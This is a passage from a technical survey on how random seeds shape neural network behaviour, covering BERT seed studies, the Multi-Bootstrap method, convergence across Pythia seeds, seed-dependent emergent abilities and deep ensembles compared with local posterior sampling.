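Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of BERT-Base, a smaller version of BERT, from different seeds and released them all so that others could study the effects of seeds without pretraining their own models. They tested gender associations with Winogender, a set of 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. They trained five small pronoun classifiers on top of each copy, leaving the copy unchanged.

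Accuracy was 62.6%, plus or minus 1.2 points, a variation that chance could produce on a test of 720 sentences. The correlation with occupational statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed.

Some of that range could come from the small classifiers, which had their own random seeds. To check, the researchers averaged the five correlations for each pretraining seed. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. They then averaged random sets of five correlations drawn from all the runs, regardless of pretraining seed, and those averages had a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the two standard deviations would be about the same.

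To estimate each seed's share of the variance from these figures, let P be the variance due to the pretraining seed and C the variance due to the classifier seed. The average of five runs from one pretraining seed has variance P + C/5, while the average of five randomly chosen runs has variance (P + C)/5. Using the two standard deviations to solve for P and C, we find that the pretraining seed accounts for about 96% of the total variance. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be as low as two thirds.

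The researchers checked this further with 25 classifiers for each of five pretraining seeds. Four of the seeds looked more alike than before, but one still stood out, with a correlation of 0.571 compared with 0.368 for the seed they chose as a baseline (p = 0.009). They made this comparison after seeing which seed was unusual, and five seeds form ten possible pairs, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence.

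### Resampling seeds and test examples together

Suppose that a change to pretraining seems to reduce gender bias. The result could depend on which seeds the researchers happened to use, and also on which occupations happened to be in the test. Sellam and colleagues developed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both. For an average score such as accuracy, it works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row per pretraining seed and one column per test example, and enter how well each network did on each example. If there are several fine-tuning runs per network, average them.
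2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some seeds appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw the columns in the same way.
4. Calculate the average score from the drawn rows and columns.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty in the original average.

To compare two training methods, one calculates the difference between them in each repetition. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the new method does no better than the other. If both methods start from the same pretrained networks, each repetition uses the same seeds for both, which cancels much of the variation between networks. If the networks are unrelated, one draws the seeds separately for each method but uses the same test examples for both.

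Sellam's group tested a method that randomly swaps male and female pronouns in the training text. Briefly continuing pretraining on such text lowered the average gender correlation from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), with no significant change in accuracy. Because each network could be compared with its own earlier version, the large differences between seeds did not hide the effect.

The researchers then asked whether it would be better still to use the altered text from the start. They pretrained another 25 networks this way and compared them with the 25 that had received only the extra period. The average correlation was lower again, by about 0.06 or 0.07, but its significance depended on what they resampled:

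| What varies between repetitions | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Only seeds | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Only occupations | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds tests whether the new method would again do better on the same 60 occupations, while resampling only the occupations tests whether the same 50 networks would show the difference on other occupations. Both p-values are valid for their own questions, but each test leaves out one source of error. A researcher who wants to recommend the method needs to know whether it would work with new seeds and new occupations.

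If the estimates are normally distributed, the p-values correspond to standard errors of about 0.027 for seeds, 0.041 for occupations and 0.057 for both. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the occupations. More pretraining runs, however many, would not have reduced that part, so adding more occupations would have helped more.

The mathematical proof behind the Multi-Bootstrap covers only scores that are averages over test examples, which excludes correlations. Sellam's group expect the method to work for many other scores, but they have not proved it. The proof also describes what happens as the numbers of seeds and examples grow, so the approximation may not be very accurate with only 25 seeds.

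### Which seed changes more answers

The fine-tuning seed usually affects individual answers more than the pretraining seed does. Sellam and colleagues compared pairs of models that shared a pretraining seed with pairs that did not. The two models in every pair had different fine-tuning seeds.

| Test | Disagreement, same pretraining seed (%) | Disagreement, different pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
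| MNLI | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| HANS, pairs where the shortcut fails | 11.7 | 18.1 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| RTE, another inference task | 25.7 | 27.0 |

Changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about 65% of the total disagreement on MNLI and 95% on RTE. The researchers emphasise that a new pretraining seed added more disagreement on HANS (6.4 points) than on MNLI (3.5 points). But this was about 35% of the total on both, because models disagree more on HANS whichever seed changes. Accuracy on these HANS pairs still varied over a range of nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

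Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, studied the same question with five sizes of BERT. They pretrained each size from ten seeds and fine-tuned each result five times per task. For every test example i, they recorded c = 1 if a model was right and c = 0 if it was wrong, and split the expected error into three parts:

error = (1 − E[c])² + Var_P(E_F[c]) + E_P[Var_F(c)]

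Here P is the pretraining seed and F the fine-tuning seed. The first term measures how far the average over all runs is from the correct answer. The second is the variance between pretraining runs after averaging over fine-tuning, and the third is the variance between fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained network. Averaging over the MNLI test examples gave these results:

| Size of BERT | Error (%) | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Pretraining share of variance |
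|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 32% |
| Small | 23.2 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 32% |
| Medium | 21.1 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 26% |
| Base | 18.7 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 19% |
| Large | 16.1 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 14% |

Across three tasks, fine-tuning variance was two to eight times as large as pretraining variance. When two models differ in both seeds, the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right is twice the total variance. This share is 10.6% for BERT-Mini and 10.0% for BERT-Large. BERT-Large makes far fewer errors, but two copies of it differ almost as often, so they share a smaller proportion of their mistakes. These figures exclude examples where the two models predict different wrong labels, so the rate at which their labels disagree would be somewhat higher.

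This much variation complicates comparing two models on individual examples. In a simple comparison, BERT-Large was wrong and BERT-Base right on 4.5% of MNLI pairs. But two copies of BERT-Base with different fine-tuning seeds differ on more than 8%, so chance could explain many of BERT-Large's apparent failures.

Zhong and colleagues subtracted this noise when they compared BERT-Large with BERT-Mini. They first combined the five fine-tunings of each pretrained network. On 4.22% of pairs, the large models were right less often than the small ones by at least 40 percentage points. The researchers then formed two groups, each containing half of the large models and half of the small ones. Since the groups had the same mix of sizes, any difference between them was due to chance, and a gap that large appeared on just 0.35% of pairs. The difference implies that BERT-Large is really worse on at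 least 3.9% of pairs, even though its overall accuracy is about ten points higher.

Faulty labels explain only some of these cases. An author examined pairs that the small models almost always got right and the large ones almost always got wrong, and found that 66% had clearly correct labels, compared with 86% of other pairs.

### Why bias and task answers can depend on different seeds

The pretraining seed accounted for at most a third of the variance in Zhong's task answers, but most of the variance in Sellam's gender correlations. One likely reason is that fine-tuning trains all models towards the same correct labels, which removes many of the differences in task performance left by pretraining. The labels for pronoun resolution constrain gender associations much less, because a model can choose the right person while still being more confident when the pronoun fits the stereotype.

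Fine-tuning adjusted the whole BERT network for tasks such as MNLI, but for Winogender, Sellam's group kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. This second stage could do little to change the effects of pretraining, which could account for much of the 96% share. Fine-tuning each whole network on the pronoun task would show how much.

A new fine-tuning seed may also cause mostly scattered changes, which largely cancel out in an average score. A pretraining seed that shifts many answers in the same direction moves that score more, even if it changes fewer answers. This may be why pretraining accounted for an estimated 71% of the variance in pronoun accuracy in D'Amour's study, although those scores all lay within half a percentage point of each other.

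In D'Amour's sentence similarity models, the pretraining seed accounted for about 30% of the variance in gender correlation and 19% of the variance in task score. With only five pretraining runs, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that pretraining affects bias measures more than task scores is suggestive at best.

### Later studies of the 25 networks

Other researchers have used the released networks to test for seed effects in new tasks. *MultiContrievers* (2024) turned all 25 into retrievers, which find documents relevant to a query. The retrievers reached identical training losses but had widely different benchmark scores. On four data sets, the best seeds beat all but one of the models trained with labelled examples, though this comparison favours the seeds because it picks the best of 25 after the test. Different seeds did best on different data sets, so choosing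 the winner on a single benchmark would not identify a generally superior retriever.

Five of the pretraining runs include checkpoints saved during training. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) found that the average weight initially fell in two of these runs and rose in the other three, before reaching roughly the same value in all five. The pretraining loss fell at about the same rate in every run, so it did not reveal this difference. It is not known whether the difference affects behaviour after fine-tuning, and five runs would be too few to establish a link.

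*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) measured gender bias in copies of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, saved during pretraining, and found that the bias fluctuated. A difference in bias between two models trained from different seeds could therefore partly reflect where each was in its fluctuations when pretraining ended.

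## Generative language models trained from different seeds

Generative language models, the kind behind chatbots, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike BERT, they predict each token from only the text before it. For any context, only one set of next-token probabilities gives the lowest possible loss, so two models that reached that minimum would make the same predictions. Larger models have lower loss, so we might expect two large models trained from different seeds to differ less than two small ones.

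Training the same model from different seeds gives almost the same loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. With five runs in each group, these figures are too uncertain to rank. But two models with equal loss or equal accuracy can still make different errors.

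### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends Pythia, a public family of language models made for research on training, to study such differences. It adds nine models, each with a new seed, at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. With the five original models, this makes ten seeds per size and 50 runs. Every run used the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens, and took 143,000 steps of roughly 2 million tokens each. The seed controlled the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

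Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds of the same size, with two exceptions among the largest models. The researchers also trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech or sentiment, from each model's internal features. The classifiers' scores changed in much the same way over training in every run, so the information became similarly easy to extract, though two networks could still store it differently. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) also found similar internal organisation across four seeds of a model with 3 million weights, but mainly by comparing two-dimensional pictures of that organisation.

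Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal's group compared each model's choices with those of the first seed, using Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on the chosen answer and not just on whether it was right. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular options, two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5% of questions. The researchers suspect that kappa peaks early because all the models initially favour the same wrong answers, so the peak probably doesn't reflect shared ability.

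Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, as they did for BERT. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Unlike Sellam's group, they did not resample the test examples, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

### The two unstable runs

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. The researchers looked for scores more than two standard deviations from the average for a model's size, on four tests where all the models could do better than chance. One such score is weak evidence by itself, because 50 models and four tests give 200 scores, and several would fall outside the limits by chance if scores followed a bell curve. But both runs also had sudden spikes in training loss and sharp drops in accuracy. Smaller models with seeds 3 and 4 trained normally, so those seeds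 don't always cause bad runs.

The weights changed unusually in these two runs well before the scores fell. For every checkpoint, the researchers calculated 14 summary statistics, such as the average size and spread of the weights. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The unstable runs entered the third state early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later returned to a previous state.

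The number of checkpoints in each state predicted the final accuracy of the 410-million-weight runs almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 means a perfect fit), but such a fit is easy to get with only ten runs, two of them extreme. For the 160-million-weight models, which had no unstable runs, R² was 0.03. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict reliably, so engineers could not yet use it to stop bad runs early.

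### Measuring the distance between seeds

Comparing chosen answers ignores most of what a language model computes, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the full distributions. For a context s and two seeds with weights θ and θ′, they define convergence as

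conv(s) = −E[KL(p_θ(· | s) ‖ p_θ′(· | s))]

where E averages over pairs of seeds. They then average over contexts as well. The minus sign makes a higher value mean greater similarity, with 0 for identical predictions. It is simpler to think of the KL divergence itself as a distance between seeds, although it depends on the order of the two models.

The researchers prefer this measure to a correlation between the models' predictions, because the correlation can be close to zero even when the predictions are almost the same. For example, two untrained models both give nearly equal probability to every token, but their small departures from equality are unrelated.

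They applied the measure to five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text. Training had four phases:

| Training steps | Distance between seeds | Typical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Barely changes | All tokens have nearly equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Probabilities match how common each token is overall |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Probabilities begin to depend on context |
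| 2,000 to the end | Falls slowly in larger models | Predictions settle |

The rise between steps 256 and 2,000 is surprising because the loss keeps falling in every run. A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose that the correct probabilities of two possible next words are 90% and 10%. At first, two models both give 50% to each word, so each has a KL divergence of 0.37 from the correct probabilities, and the divergence between the models is 0. Later, one gives 95% and 5%, and the other 75% and 25%. Both are now closer to the correct probabilities, with divergences of 0.02 and 0.07, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.14 in one direction and 0.23 in the other.

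The last phase begins at about the time the models form induction heads, which are parts of the network that continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. For example, they predict "cat" after "the" if "the cat" has already appeared. Fehlauer's group suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two changes coincide. The learning rate also peaks around step 2,000 and then declines, so smaller adjustments to the weights might equally well help the predictions settle.

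### Which sizes and words converge

Larger models reconverged faster than smaller ones. The distance between the smallest models mostly levelled off after step 2,000, and they finished training about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues don't give an exact size at which reconvergence begins. Their five seeds included seed 3, one of the two unstable runs at 410 million weights. Four of the ten pairs at that size included this run, so the largest models may converge somewhat more than the average suggests.

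The same phases appeared on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. The last two phases also appeared in the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT networks from Sellam's group. The earlier phases could not be checked there because the MultiBERTs have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000. In the larger PolyPythias models, next-token predictions on ordinary text grew more similar across seeds, but agreement on multiple-choice answers stayed about level.

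Convergence also depended strongly on the kind of word. The models ended up most alike where the next token was common or a function word, such as "the", "of" or "she". They differed more on content words, such as nouns, adjectives and verbs, and on rare tokens, where they ended further apart than before training. Even in models with 410 million weights, predictions for singular nouns, plural nouns and names ended no closer than they began. Predictions for verbs converged more, although forms such as "running" and "eaten" converged less than "run" and "ran". Function words are also common, but a regression that included both frequency and word type supported an effect of each.

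In a sample of individual tokens, the average KL divergence between seeds was 0.04 for the ending "ied" and 0.06 for "'t", which the preceding letters often make almost inevitable. It was about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the range and highest, at 2.87, for the capitalised fragment "LEY". For comparison, the smaller of the two divergences given earlier for classifiers with 99% and 55% confidence in the same class was 0.54.

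### Lasting effects of the starting weights

Models that share their starting weights can remain unusually similar after training on the same documents in different orders. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found evidence of this with an indirect test. They fine-tuned one model, the teacher, to name a particular animal as its favourite, and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They trained another model, the student, on those numbers and checked whether it had become more likely to name the same animal.

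These results are for Pythia models with 160 million weights. A student counts as a success if it gave the animal a higher probability than every comparison student trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful students (%) | Median increase in probability among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretraining run | 97 | 35.3 |
| Only starting weights | 47 | 6.0 |
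| Only data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Sharing the starting weights made transfer much more common, while sharing the data order made little difference. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that starting weights matter more than data order. But the pattern did not hold for a second family of models with 1 billion weights. In that family, 37% of students succeeded when the models shared starting weights but not a training corpus, compared with 48% when they shared a corpus but not starting weights. The test also measures how easily a preference passes between models, which may depend on more than how similar their functions are.

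### Whether the trend continues in larger models

The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights, far fewer than current chatbots. DataDecide, another public collection, includes models with 1 billion weights, trained with three pretraining seeds on each of 25 versions of the training data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made 150 safety-trained models from this collection. Refusal rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run and 0.811 between runs with different pretraining seeds.

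Evidence from larger models mostly concerns average scores:

- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds of models with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy varied greatly on most tests, even when the data order was fixed. The exceptions were HellaSwag, the text-continuation test, and the models' ability to predict Wikipedia text.
- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% across a set of tests, but their scores on BLiMP differed by up to 1.6 points. The study was examining the effect of an extra training stage on artificial sequences. That stage improved the test average by 1.7 to 1.9 points in every seed, while its effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.
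- For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), researchers trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. Van der Wal and colleagues report that these models are not public, so others can't measure the distance between their predictions.

It is unclear whether any public set of models pretrained from different seeds includes models with more than 1 billion weights. Fehlauer's trend is based on five model sizes, the largest of which has one seventeenth as many weights as the 7-billion-weight models.

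There is a mathematical reason to expect some convergence. Let ε be a model's excess loss, the amount by which its average loss per token exceeds the lowest possible value. This equals the average KL divergence of its predictions from the correct ones. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and the total variation between two models cannot exceed the sum of their total variations from the correct probabilities. For two models with the same excess loss, it follows that

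average total variation between them ≤ √(2ε)

If the excess loss approaches zero, the two models must become the same on text like their training data. But the limit on how much they can differ falls slowly. With an excess loss of 0.02, their probabilities could still differ by an average total variation of 0.2. Nobody knows the excess loss of models trained on natural text, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The argument also doesn't apply to inputs unlike the training data.

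### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Researchers call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models get larger. Some think a certain size makes the ability possible, while others think the jump comes from strict scoring, such as giving no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a third explanation, that at some sizes only some seeds produce a model with the ability, and the probability of getting such a model rises gradually with size.

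Suppose 20% of runs at one model size learn a task and score 90%, while the rest score 0%. The average is 18%. If 60% of runs succeed at the next size, the average rises to 54%. A researcher who trains one model at each size is more likely to see a jump from 0% to 90% than any other result, and could easily conclude that the ability becomes possible only at the larger size.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with small models that learned to add numbers. They trained models from 200 seeds at each model size on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed one high and one low cluster. Models with a single layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide they were, even though they added numbers of familiar length perfectly. A minimum size therefore seems necessary, but some runs succeeded at sizes well below those at which most runs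 did.

Strict scoring did not cause the two clusters. The scores still split into two groups when the researchers replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token in the answer, a measure that changes smoothly as a model improves.

Training large models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models. They gave the last attention layer (which combines information from different tokens) and the output layer new random weights. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

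When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored close to 0%. At 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above 25%. With 1.5 billion weights, every copy reached that level when the questions made up 10% of the text, so the larger model was more consistent.

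This experiment is weaker evidence than the addition task. The copies that scored near 0% had failed to give their answers in the required format, so the split largely reflected whether a copy had learned the format. All the copies also shared most of their pretrained weights. The results show that retraining part of a language model can produce two distinct outcomes, but not how often separate pretraining runs would do so.

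A test of English grammar complicates the idea that larger models converge. Small models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The example questions fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler one based on word order. Other sentences in the training text favoured one rule or the other. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, always following the correct rule scores 100% and always following the simpler one scores 0%.

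When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, the scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but two models trained from different seeds could give opposite answers to every test sentence. Some models learned the simpler rule even when all the other sentences favoured the correct one. More capacity can therefore make models from different seeds differ more when the training data support two rules.

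### Fine-tuning seeds

Average scores can also hide differences that arise during fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* measures these differences by consistency, the share of examples on which two models give the same answer. The study fine-tuned one pretrained RoBERTa-large model with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Like BERT, RoBERTa-large is not generative.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two models gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. This is about a third of the error rate, so most errors were shared.

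The paper's main example of hidden inconsistency is MRPC, a task in which a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy averaged about 90% with a standard deviation of 0.93 points, yet the paper reports that pairs of models were both right on only 52.3% of examples. These figures can't all be correct, because two models that are each wrong on about 10% of examples must both be right on at least about 80%. The figures for CB, a small inference task, contain a similar contradiction.

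Some of the largest variation may come from runs that failed. RTE, an inference task with two possible answers, is in both of the study's test collections. Average accuracy was 84.0% in one collection but 69.6% in the other, where the standard deviation was 18.2 points. Three runs at 84% and two at 48%, close to guessing, would give the same average and almost the same standard deviation. If that happened, the seed mainly determined whether training worked.

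*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows that the fine-tuning seed can affect a model's accuracy much more than its other behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights using three seeds, and accuracy varied more between seeds than it did with any change they tested to the data or training recipe. But in every run, the model wrote all its reasoning in Greek, as intended, and the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long. Most of the models in the study were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. The researchers don't know whether this design makes accuracy more sensitive to the seed.

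## Seed ensembles compared with sampling around one solution

Disagreement between seeds is a problem when answers must be repeatable, but it helps when one averages several networks, because correct predictions from some can outweigh errors from others. Seed ensembles rely only on this effect, yet they often give better probabilities than methods that approximate a Bayesian posterior around one trained network. Fort and colleagues proposed that separate training runs reach different functions, while samples drawn around one solution stay close to the same function.

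### The success of deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended about five networks per ensemble, each trained on the full training set. Bagging, an older method, trains each network on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made the neural networks' results worse, and the randomness in ordinary training already provided enough variety without it.

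The benefit levels off quickly, as the ImageNet results show. Log loss here is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

| Networks averaged | Error (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.789 |

Lakshminarayanan's group also compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on after training and averages one network's predictions over many random choices of which parts to disable. Ensembles did better on handwritten digits and house numbers. On pictures of letters, digit classifiers using Monte Carlo dropout still gave some very confident answers, whereas ensembles became less certain as they got larger.

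Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, extended the comparison to damaged images. They included variational inference, which fits a simple distribution over weights, such as a separate bell curve for each weight, to the posterior. Their main measure was the Brier score:

Brier score = Σ꜀ (p꜀ − y꜀)²

Here p꜀ is the predicted probability of class c, and y꜀ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a completely confident wrong one scores 2. The table gives medians over 80 damaged versions of each test set (16 kinds of damage at five strengths).

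| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier score | CIFAR-10, calibration error | ImageNet, Brier score | ImageNet, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout was about as well calibrated as the ensemble, so the ensemble's better Brier score must come mostly from telling the classes apart more reliably. The variational inference figures are less comparable because the researchers had to change the network's design to make the method work. They also found variational inference hard to apply to ImageNet.

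Other methods outperformed ensembles in some tests. On strongly rotated or shifted MNIST digits, variational inference had the best Brier scores, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. In a test of predicting ad clicks, dropout overtook the ensemble once the researchers scrambled more than 60% of the category entries.

### One training path and several

A few ordinary networks can beat methods designed to approximate the posterior, and Fort's group suspected that this is because ensembles include several modes, meaning distinct functions and not merely distinct weights. Variational inference chooses its distribution q to minimise KL(q‖posterior), which heavily penalises q for giving probability to weights that are implausible under the posterior, including the poor settings that may lie between two good solutions. If q is a single bell curve, it therefore tends to cover one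 solution and miss the rest.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with two small image classifiers, which reached 64% and 71% accuracy, and a 20-layer ResNet, which reached 90%. They repeated some experiments with the ResNet on CIFAR-100 and with a 50-layer version on ImageNet.

The researchers saved copies of each network during training and compared the labels they predicted. Copies from the same run mostly agreed, while finished networks from different seeds disagreed much more. The nearly orthogonal weights described earlier are weaker evidence than these disagreements that the networks learned different functions, because reordering a network's neurons could also produce such weights without changing its function.

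The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the hypothesis. For the small networks, the researchers halved the learning rate every ten epochs, so the updates to the weights became smaller as training went on. Similar predictions from copies saved late in training may reflect these small updates as well as a shared mode.

### Four ways to sample around a solution

A local posterior approximation allows larger departures from the trained weights θ₀. Fort and colleagues tried four ways of drawing new networks:

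- Random directions: choose a random direction v in weight space and move a distance t along it, to θ₀ + tv. Repeat with other directions and distances.
- Dropout: disable a random part of the trained network, and repeat with different proportions disabled.
- Diagonal Gaussian: calculate the mean and standard deviation of each weight over the most recent training steps. Draw a new value for each weight independently from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation.
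- Low-rank Gaussian: find the k directions in which the recent weight vectors varied most, v₁ to v_k. Draw k random numbers zⱼ from a standard bell curve and set the weights to μ + Σⱼ zⱼvⱼ, where μ is the vector of means.

The diagonal method treats weights as varying independently, while the low-rank method keeps only the strongest patterns in how weights change together. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG, which combines both kinds of variation in one Gaussian.

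SWAG also collects its weights differently, by continuing to train after the network has converged, with a learning rate that is either high and constant or repeatedly raised and lowered (*Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2022). This makes the weights range more widely around the solution. Fort's Gaussians used weights from the last steps of a run, so they may have been narrower than SWAG's and produced less varied predictions.

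### The diversity–accuracy plot

Sampling far enough from θ₀ with any of these methods can produce very different predictions, but the resulting network may be useless. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each sampled network's accuracy, a, against its normalised disagreement with the original network, D/(1 − a). Good candidates for an ensemble combine high accuracy with high disagreement.

Two curves help in reading the plot. The upper one shows the disagreement expected if the two networks' errors were independent, from the formula given earlier. For the lower one, suppose that each of the original network's labels changes with probability p, and that a changed label is equally likely to become any of the other C − 1 classes. If the original accuracy is a*, the new accuracy is

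a = a*(1 − p) + (1 − a*)p/(C − 1)

The first term counts right answers that survive, and the second counts wrong answers that happen to become right. Disagreement is simply p, so solving for p gives

D = (C − 1)(a* − a)/(Ca* − 1)

In a ten-class task where the original network has 90% accuracy and a sampled one has 85%, random changes would produce 5.6% disagreement, or 0.38 after normalisation, while independent errors would produce 23.3%, or 1.56. If the sampled network also had 90% accuracy, the normalised values would be 0 and 1.89.

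The lower curve assumes that the original network's predictions are changed at random, so it is not a strict minimum. If only correct predictions were changed, the 85% network could disagree with the original on 5% of inputs, which is 0.33 after normalisation.

In every CIFAR-10 experiment, networks trained from new seeds offered a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than the local samples did. The local samples became more diverse mainly by becoming less accurate. The gap was wider for harder data sets and stronger networks. Even the networks trained from new seeds fell short of the upper curve, as expected, because they share many errors.

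The researchers also fitted a model in which right and wrong labels change at different rates. In the best fit for local samples from the CIFAR-100 network, about half of the wrong labels change when 5% of the right ones do. Much of the diversity from local sampling therefore comes from replacing one wrong answer with another.

### Averaging seeds, local samples or both

Fort's group tested whether diversity improves predictions by comparing a single network, an average of local samples, a seed ensemble, and an ensemble with local samples around each member. They used the network with 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and drew ten samples around each solution, rejecting any with validation accuracy below 65%.

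Seed ensembles improved accuracy and the Brier score more than local sampling did, and combining the two helped further, on both clean and corrupted images. Averaging each network's weights over the last few epochs of training also helped, which suggests that ordinary training had not found the best point near each solution. On ImageNet, sampling along random directions was the best local method tested, and adding it to a seed ensemble again improved on the ensemble alone.

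The researchers then gave the CIFAR-10 networks house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured Jensen–Shannon divergence among five networks from each source:

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Different seeds | 0.384 |
| Random directions | 0.155 |
| One training path | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Averaging nearly identical predictions cannot reduce overconfidence, so these differences may explain why ensembles did so well on shifted data in Ovadia's study. However, the networks from different seeds were also fully trained, whereas most local samples were copies of a trained network, altered without further training. Part of the ensembles' advantage could therefore come from having better members as well as more diverse ones.

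### Weak points in the explanation

Some of the paper's plots use t-SNE, which reduces each network's predictions to a point on a flat map. Networks from one training path form a tight group, far from the groups of other seeds. But t-SNE is designed mainly to keep close neighbours together and can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the plots cannot show how different the functions are or whether anything lies between them. The disagreement rates and divergences do not have this problem.

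The result also covers only the local methods the researchers tried. A wider Gaussian, or one fitted with SWAG's learning rates, might reach more varied functions without losing as much accuracy. Five seeds require five training runs, while local samples require one run and little or no further training. For someone with enough compute for only one run, the relevant comparison is between local sampling and a single network.

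Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is another way to explore a posterior. It takes random steps through weight space, chosen so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In an appendix, Fort and colleagues tested a version that raises the learning rate at the start of each cycle to help the network leave its current solution, then lowers it. They ran three cycles of 50 epochs from each of three starting points, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

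Networks from different cycles of the same run were significantly less diverse than independently trained networks, although the researchers thought the method did well in absolute terms. Three cycles are a short exploration, so this is weak evidence about how diverse networks from a much longer MCMC run or exact sampling would be.

### Sampling around several solutions

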